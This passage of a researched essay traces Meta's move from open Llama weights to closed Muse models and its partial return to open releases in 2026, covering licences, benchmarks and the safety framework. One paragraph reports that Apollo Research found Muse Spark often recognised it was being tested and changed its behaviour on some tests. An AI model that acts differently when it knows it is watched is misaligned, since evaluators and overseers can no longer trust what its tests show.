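Zuckerberg responded by paying to bring in new leadership. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, for a 49% stake (The Next Web, 2026). The shares were non-voting and valued the company at $29 billion (MediaPost, *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*). Scale's 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a handful of engineers and researchers. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) described the investment as the price of hiring them, which seems about right, since the stake gave Meta no control.

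Zuckerberg had put Wang in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) by June 30, when Goldman (2025) reported the reorganization in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. MSL included FAIR, the product teams and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. Former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman ran products and applied research, and Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta called a misrepresentation.

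Meta was also spending far more on computers. On July 30 it forecast capital expenditure of $66 billion to $72 billion for 2025, with a midpoint about $30 billion above 2024's total, and expected a similar increase in 2026. Susan Li, its finance chief, did not expect generative AI to contribute much revenue in either year, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

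On July 14, the New York Times reported that Wang and a few other senior people at MSL had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. This was the first public sign that the new leaders might change the policy on weights. According to a summary on Investing.com, *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), the talks were preliminary and Zuckerberg would have to approve any change, but teams had already stopped running new tests on Behemoth.

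Meta replied that its position on open source was "unchanged". It said it would keep releasing leading open models, had never released everything, and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models". In *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, the technology writer M. G. Siegler quoted the statement and compared it to the rewriting of history in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### The memo and the earnings call

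Zuckerberg published his memo *Personal Superintelligence* on July 30, the day Meta reported its quarterly results. He wrote that superintelligence was now in sight. On the earnings call, he defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". He wanted everyone to have a personal version of it, perhaps through smart glasses, and contrasted this with the aim of unnamed companies to automate all valuable work.

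Zuckerberg wrote four sentences about open source in the memo. He said the world should share in "the benefits of superintelligence" as broadly as possible, but he warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He ended by returning to the aim of empowering people.

The first sentence is compatible with releasing no weights at all, because Meta could share a model's benefits through a closed assistant in WhatsApp. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that wide access to models was itself a protection, but now he treated it as something that might add to the danger. He did not say why the earlier argument had stopped working, or whether it failed only for superintelligence.

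He also promised only a limited change. The warning concerned future superintelligence, and he did not name a model that Meta would withhold or mention the risk levels in the February framework. On the call, his example of AI improving itself was a group of agents built from Llama 4 that made small improvements to Facebook's algorithm. Meta had already released the weights of two Llama 4 models, so the example gave little evidence of a new danger in releasing weights.

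JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked on the call whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg said it had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had always released some models and kept others, and he expected it to keep producing leading open models. But it would hold some back, partly because of the safety concerns in the memo. He added that some models were now so large that few outsiders could use them, and Meta had to consider whether releasing them was "primarily helping competitors".

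The claim of continuity was literally true. Meta had withheld a mid-sized Llama 2 model, and Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything. But the company had distributed the largest finished model of each Llama generation up to Llama 3, and a closed flagship would end that practice.

His point about size was sound but incomplete. Stored as 8-bit numbers, Behemoth's weights would take up about 2,000 gigabytes, more than three eight-chip servers could hold, whereas one such server could hold the 405-billion-parameter Llama. But Meta had released that earlier model despite the same difficulty, because cloud companies could host it and others could distil it. As models get larger, more of their direct users are well-equipped companies, many of which compete with Meta. Zuckerberg's worry about competitors was the clearest departure from his 2024 letter,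 in which he had written that releasing any one model did not give away "a massive advantage".

### The reception

Some coverage reported decisions that Zuckerberg had not announced. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* said that Meta would no longer release its most advanced models. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) said he would keep superintelligence "under proprietary wraps". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* was more careful, suggesting that he was "laying the groundwork" for a less open future while promising to release some work.

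Siegler had no doubt that the memo marked a reversal. "Bye bye open source," he wrote in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, a line-by-line commentary. He found the safety reason suspicious, because Meta had shown little interest in such warnings when the rest of the industry was making them. He read the memo as a pitch to investors, who needed a new story after Llama's disappointments, and to researchers who were turning down enormous offers. Two weeks earlier, however, he had written that a closed flagship might be the right decision, and he expected Meta to release older and smaller models selectively.

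The timing fits Siegler's reading, but Zuckerberg had raised the safety condition before that summer. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, recalled that he had said on a 2024 podcast that a big enough change in capabilities might make release unsafe. Zuckerberg and Meta's spokespeople were the main people arguing that the company's position had not changed, and that remark was their best evidence. ITdaily, in *Is Meta Reversing its Stance on Open-Source AI?*, reported that he denied making a U-turn but still found it striking that Meta, of all companies, was now citing security as a reason to close AI.

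Andrea Miotti and other safety advocates had argued in 2024 that giving away powerful models would help attackers, and in the memo Zuckerberg accepted that this might apply to superintelligence. He added no threshold or outside check to the February framework, under which Meta judged its own models. Keeping weights private would also not reduce the danger of building a superintelligence that its makers could not control, and he was announcing a much larger effort to build one.

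### The evidence for each cause

Weak models were the best-documented problem. Llama 4 had disappointed developers, Behemoth had stalled, and CNBC's sources later called the Llama 4 release a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's change of course. Weak models gave Meta a reason to rebuild its team, but they do not by themselves explain secrecy, because a company that has fallen behind has fewer secrets worth protecting.

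Hiring is a possible link. CNBC had reported in July that MSL's leaders and highly paid recruits questioned the open-source policy and favoured a more powerful closed model. This matched the Times's account of the talks about Behemoth. In February 2024 Zuckerberg had told investors that openness helped Meta recruit. On the July 2025 call, he said people were excited to join because of the computing power and the chance to reach billions of users, and did not mention openness.

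Zuckerberg's remark about helping competitors is evidence that competition was a motive, but it does not show which competitors he had in mind. Neither his memo nor his answer to Anmuth mentioned China. The fullest account of resentment towards DeepSeek appeared only in December, when CNBC reported that some people at Meta were upset that R1 had used "pieces of Llama's architecture". CNBC's sources said this strengthened the view inside Meta that the company should overhaul its strategy. eWeek's *From ‘Llama’ to ‘Avocado’* (2025) described frustration at foreign competitors more generally, but it relied on CNBC's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

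It is easy to overstate what DeepSeek took from Meta. Meta had described Llama's architecture, the design of its network, in published papers, so withholding the weights would not have hidden it. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model. Siegler thought DeepSeek might have distilled Llama, which means training its own model on Llama's answers, but for the two Llama-based models it published, DeepSeek did the reverse and trained Llama on R1's answers. R1's success could also be a reason for Meta to keep releasing weights. Meta had argued in 2024 that America should supply the world's standard open models, and a strong Chinese alternative made that argument more urgent.

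Cost had clearly become a bigger consideration. Zuckerberg had told Patel that he would give away a $10 billion model as long as it helped Meta, and the company was now spending several times that each year on infrastructure. Siegler wrote that Meta had apparently asked partners to help pay for Llama, but none agreed because they could have the model for free. In his answer to Anmuth, Zuckerberg called the spending "a massive bet" and said he wanted it to go towards the best products for Meta's own users. He did not say that Meta would sell access to a closed model. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) raised that possibility in December.

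Meta had a written safety policy, and Zuckerberg had warned about superintelligence, but the company had not announced that any of its models had tested at the policy's high or critical risk level. Press reports attributed Behemoth's delay to poor performance, not to safety concerns.

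## Closed Muse models and the partial return to open weights (August 2025 to December 2026)

In October 2025, after the July memo, Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL. The cuts affected FAIR, the lab that had made Meta known for open research, and the product and infrastructure teams, but not the small group building the next models. In November Yann LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year to found a company working on "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long argued that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, so his departure had at least as much to do with research direction as with openness. Still, Meta lost its most prominent internal advocate of open release while it was deciding what to do with its next model.

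That model was code-named Avocado. CNBC reported in December that its launch had slipped into the first quarter of 2026 and that Meta might keep it closed. Bloomberg added that Meta might sell access to it, and that the team was training it partly on the outputs of other companies' open models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

### Muse Spark

The reports of a closed model were correct. On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, a reasoning model that accepts text, images and speech. Anyone could use it for free in Meta's AI app, and selected partners could build on it through a private interface. It was the first flagship language model Meta had launched without open weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights, but Meta had never released Behemoth or the mid-sized Llama 2. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also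 did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture or training data. It had published all three for the first LLaMA.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model's results at length but does not explain why the company was withholding the weights. The safety section suggests one possible reason. Muse Spark's refusal to help with biological and chemical weapons depended partly on "system-level guardrails", which operate outside the model, so someone running the weights themselves could leave them out. Meta judged the model safe "given its deployment context", but did not say that an open release would have failed its tests.

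The same post reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often recognized that it was being tested and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta found early signs that this changed the model's behaviour on a small subset of tests, none of them about dangerous abilities, and decided that it was not a reason to delay the launch. Because the model was closed, Meta could still withdraw it if that decision proved wrong, which would not have been possible after releasing the weights.

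Competitive secrecy is a less convincing explanation if the aim was to protect the model's abilities. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* noted that Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, on most benchmarks. It called the launch arguably a "relative regression" for Meta, whose largest Llama 3 models had led other open-weight models on release. Meta did have a training method worth protecting, which it said could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Releasing the weights would not reveal that method, although it would expose the model's architecture and make the model easier to distil.

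Zuckerberg said on launch day that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). He gave no date. Even so, many developers saw the closed release as a loss. The software engineer Addy Osmani sympathized with them but thought competition, safety and regulation gave Meta reasons for caution. He hoped the company would reconsider.

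### Zuckerberg's August essay

On August 10, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, and Meta released a small open model the same day. Open models take up only a small part of the essay, though ABC News headlined its report *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Zuckerberg argued that the main danger of superintelligence is that a few people, companies or governments, or an AI system itself, will control it. He also argued that no single system could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about what is good. He wanted many systems with different owners to check one another, as competing institutions do in a democracy.

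His main example was a superintelligent lawyer. He argued that if only one person had one, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody did, trials would be fairer than they are today. He made the same argument about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their own systems first.

The lawyer example works because the two sides of a lawsuit do much the same job. Attack and defence in biology are less alike, as Andrea Miotti objected in 2024. Zuckerberg now answered that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. He proposed tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new medicines, and said the strategy should change "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Controls on materials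 would help regardless of which model an attacker used. But waiting for harmful examples is a poor rule for open weights, because Meta cannot recall them once they are released.

Releasing models also does not necessarily distribute power. Zuckerberg wrote that a self-improving AI system might get 100 times more intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity, and so overpower everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposed that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to keep up, and devote most of it to goals that people choose. Releasing weights does little toward this, because a person who downloads a model gets no extra computers to run it on.

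In the essay, he repeated his 2024 arguments that defenders would have more computing power than criminals and that open-source software had proved more secure. He added that companies dealing with recent security incidents, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had used open models to patch their systems. But he did not mention Apple's control over Meta's apps or the savings Meta might make when outsiders improve its models, which were the reasons he gave in July 2024 for why openness benefited Meta itself.

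Zuckerberg repeated his caution of July 2025 only briefly, acknowledging "risks to releasing capable models" before writing that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that MSL was up and running. This attributes the pause to the reorganization, whereas the 2025 memo had stressed safety. Meta still planned to release only "some" models, in line with the memo's selective approach.

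#### Foreign models, training data and distillation

Zuckerberg opposed restricting Americans' access to foreign open models because it would leave them with worse AI and fewer suppliers. In practice, this mostly meant Chinese models. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that before that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one. Zuckerberg supported keeping export controls on chips, which he said had slowed foreign laboratories.

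He blamed part of the American lag on legal restrictions on training data, which he wrote were greater for American laboratories than for foreign ones. He argued that the United States could not lead in open models unless it removed some of these restrictions. He also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Until July 2024, Meta's own licences had forbidden developers to use Llama's outputs to improve other companies' models.

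He also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could make the country lose its lead. His proposals would help Meta by giving it cheaper data and more freedom to learn from its competitors' models. That benefit does not make his arguments wrong, and looser rules on distillation would also help small open-source developers. But he said little in the essay about what data owners, or the companies whose models others copy, would lose.

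#### The board

Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta would therefore give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. On paper, this was a real change from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April. That framework let either the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, whose division built the models, or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a deployment.

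It is less clear how much the directors can restrain Zuckerberg. He acknowledged in the essay that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", and his shares give him enough votes to choose the directors. He did not publish the criteria in the essay or say what would happen if the directors found that a release had broken them.

### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Glimmer with the essay. It is a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Meta's larger Muse models, and is small enough to run on a well-equipped personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommended it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants that keep private data on the user's own machine. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 has no limit on company size and no list of forbidden uses, so it avoids both of the Open Source Initiative's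 original objections to Llama's licence. But a licence alone does not meet the Initiative's stricter definition for AI.

Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion, or about 5%, are active for each token. It can take in up to a million tokens at once and accepts images, audio and video as well as text. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company ran it on two linked Apple Mac Studio desktops with a terabyte of memory between them. The weights would fit in that memory if stored as 8-bit numbers, which would take up about 816 gigabytes, but not as 16-bit numbers, which would need twice as much.

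Meta based Muse Spark Open on Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model from August, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). Some observers suspected that Meta was giving away a model it had spoiled during safety training, because the release came after the stronger Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thought this unlikely. The open version scored only one point below 1.2 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a small loss in exchange for safer behaviour.

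#### How it compared with Chinese models

Meta's claim to have the best American open-weight model was well founded. On JobBench, a test of AI agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, compared with 31.1 and 27.2 for two other American models, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. These are Meta's own figures, but Lambert also judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin.

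Muse Spark Open had mixed results against Chinese models. It scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind Kimi K3 (85), GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. It scored 89.2 on MCP-Atlas, where a model must work out which of 220 software tools a task needs and in what order to use them, and beat every competitor in Meta's table. Lambert placed it behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 overall, though both had come out two or three months earlier, in July and August. He estimated that the new American releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

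He also expected developers to adopt Muse Spark Open faster than its scores alone would suggest, because Western open models usually attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and strength. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang expected Chinese developers to use the model too, and welcomed the prospect. Less than a year earlier, CNBC had described resentment inside Meta that DeepSeek had borrowed from Llama. Wang's view was closer to Nick Clegg's 2024 argument that America gains when the rest of the world builds on its models.

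#### The Muse Model License

For the larger model, Meta wrote a new licence, the Muse Model License, instead of reusing Glimmer's. It lets most developers adapt the model and ship it in their own software without paying. Products must carry a "Built with Muse" label, and Meta prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses, as it had with Llama.

The main commercial restriction requires companies with more than $20 million in revenue to reach a separate agreement with Meta, though published accounts of the clause differ. Riley described it as applying to companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert gave the threshold as $20 million a month across the whole business, which is 12 times as high. On either account, the clause appears intended to give Meta a share of the revenue when cloud companies resell its work.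 Lambert compared it to clauses that other open-model developers use for this purpose. Zuckerberg had wanted such a share from Llama in 2024, but Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users applied to only a few very large companies. The new threshold would apply to much smaller hosting companies.

Lambert's strongest criticism was that the terms also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it. Developers therefore cannot be sure whether they may use text from Muse Spark Open to train other models. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that American open models needed the freedom to do this. Lambert expected many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, which would make the licence a small obstacle for hobbyists and a larger one for companies with cautious lawyers.

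Kitson linked the release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork. That is probably a minor factor at most. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the law's category for the most powerful, and a model whose licence has a revenue limit and forbidden uses would have difficulty qualifying as open source.

### The release test

Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. That framework was apparently the successor to the April framework, which had replaced the 2025 Frontier AI Framework. The April framework covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and, for the first time, loss of control, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that people cannot stop. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) said that the same standards applied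 to open models, closed models and models that outsiders reach through an interface.

Under the April framework, testers usually begin with a version of the model that has no safeguards and give it the tools users would have in the planned form of release. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level, which determines the protections Meta must add. Testers then assess the residual risk by asking whether the protected model would still "substantially contribute" to one of the framework's threat scenarios. If the residual risk is acceptable, either executive can approve the release. Meta also promised to update a model's published safety report when it changes the model from closed to open.

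The order of these steps matters for open weights because users can strip out a model's safeguards. This makes little difference if the model is too weak to be dangerous without them, but it matters if the model passes only because it has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported "strong safeguards", but did not say in its release post whether the model would have passed without them. It put detailed results in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, but released the model before the full evaluation report, which it said would follow.

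The model card, as Lambert quoted it, advised developers to add their own guardrails. This is sensible advice for a company building a product, but someone who wants to misuse the model will ignore it.

### The models Meta kept closed

Dates collected by the software company Mixpeek and Meta's own announcements give the following sequence for 2026.

| Launch | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Not released |
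| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not released |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Released October 15 in modified form, as Muse Spark Open |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer | Released at launch |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Not released at launch |

Muse Spark 1.2 was closed for 71 days before its open version appeared. By then Muse Spark 1.3 had been out for 43 days and Muse Wonder for three days. In the August essay Zuckerberg had called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable", and the closed period was slightly longer than that. But one release is too few to establish a policy of waiting, and part of the time must have gone into the extra safety training. Indecision does not explain the delay, because Wang announced the plan to open 1.2 just five days after its release, when Glimmer came out.

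When Meta launched the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Wang described 1.3 as better than any current Chinese model and competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If he was right, publishing the weights would have given Meta the leading open-weight model, which Muse Spark Open was not.

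Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the two Wonder models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, as the company's most capable and says they are built on larger base models than Muse Spark 1.3. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's paid services, while Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Meta's coding tool, Muse Code. Lambert ranked the two models just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Zuckerberg had told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that giving a model away would become "trickier" once it was more of the product itself, and Meta was now selling access to its models.

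According to Kitson's summary of a Bloomberg report, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasted this with Zuckerberg's recent warning on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two positions are compatible if "secret" means unavailable, because customers can use Muse Wonder even though they cannot download it. But by that definition, OpenAI and Anthropic are not keeping their best models secret either when they sell access to them, so the warning would not be an argument for open weights.
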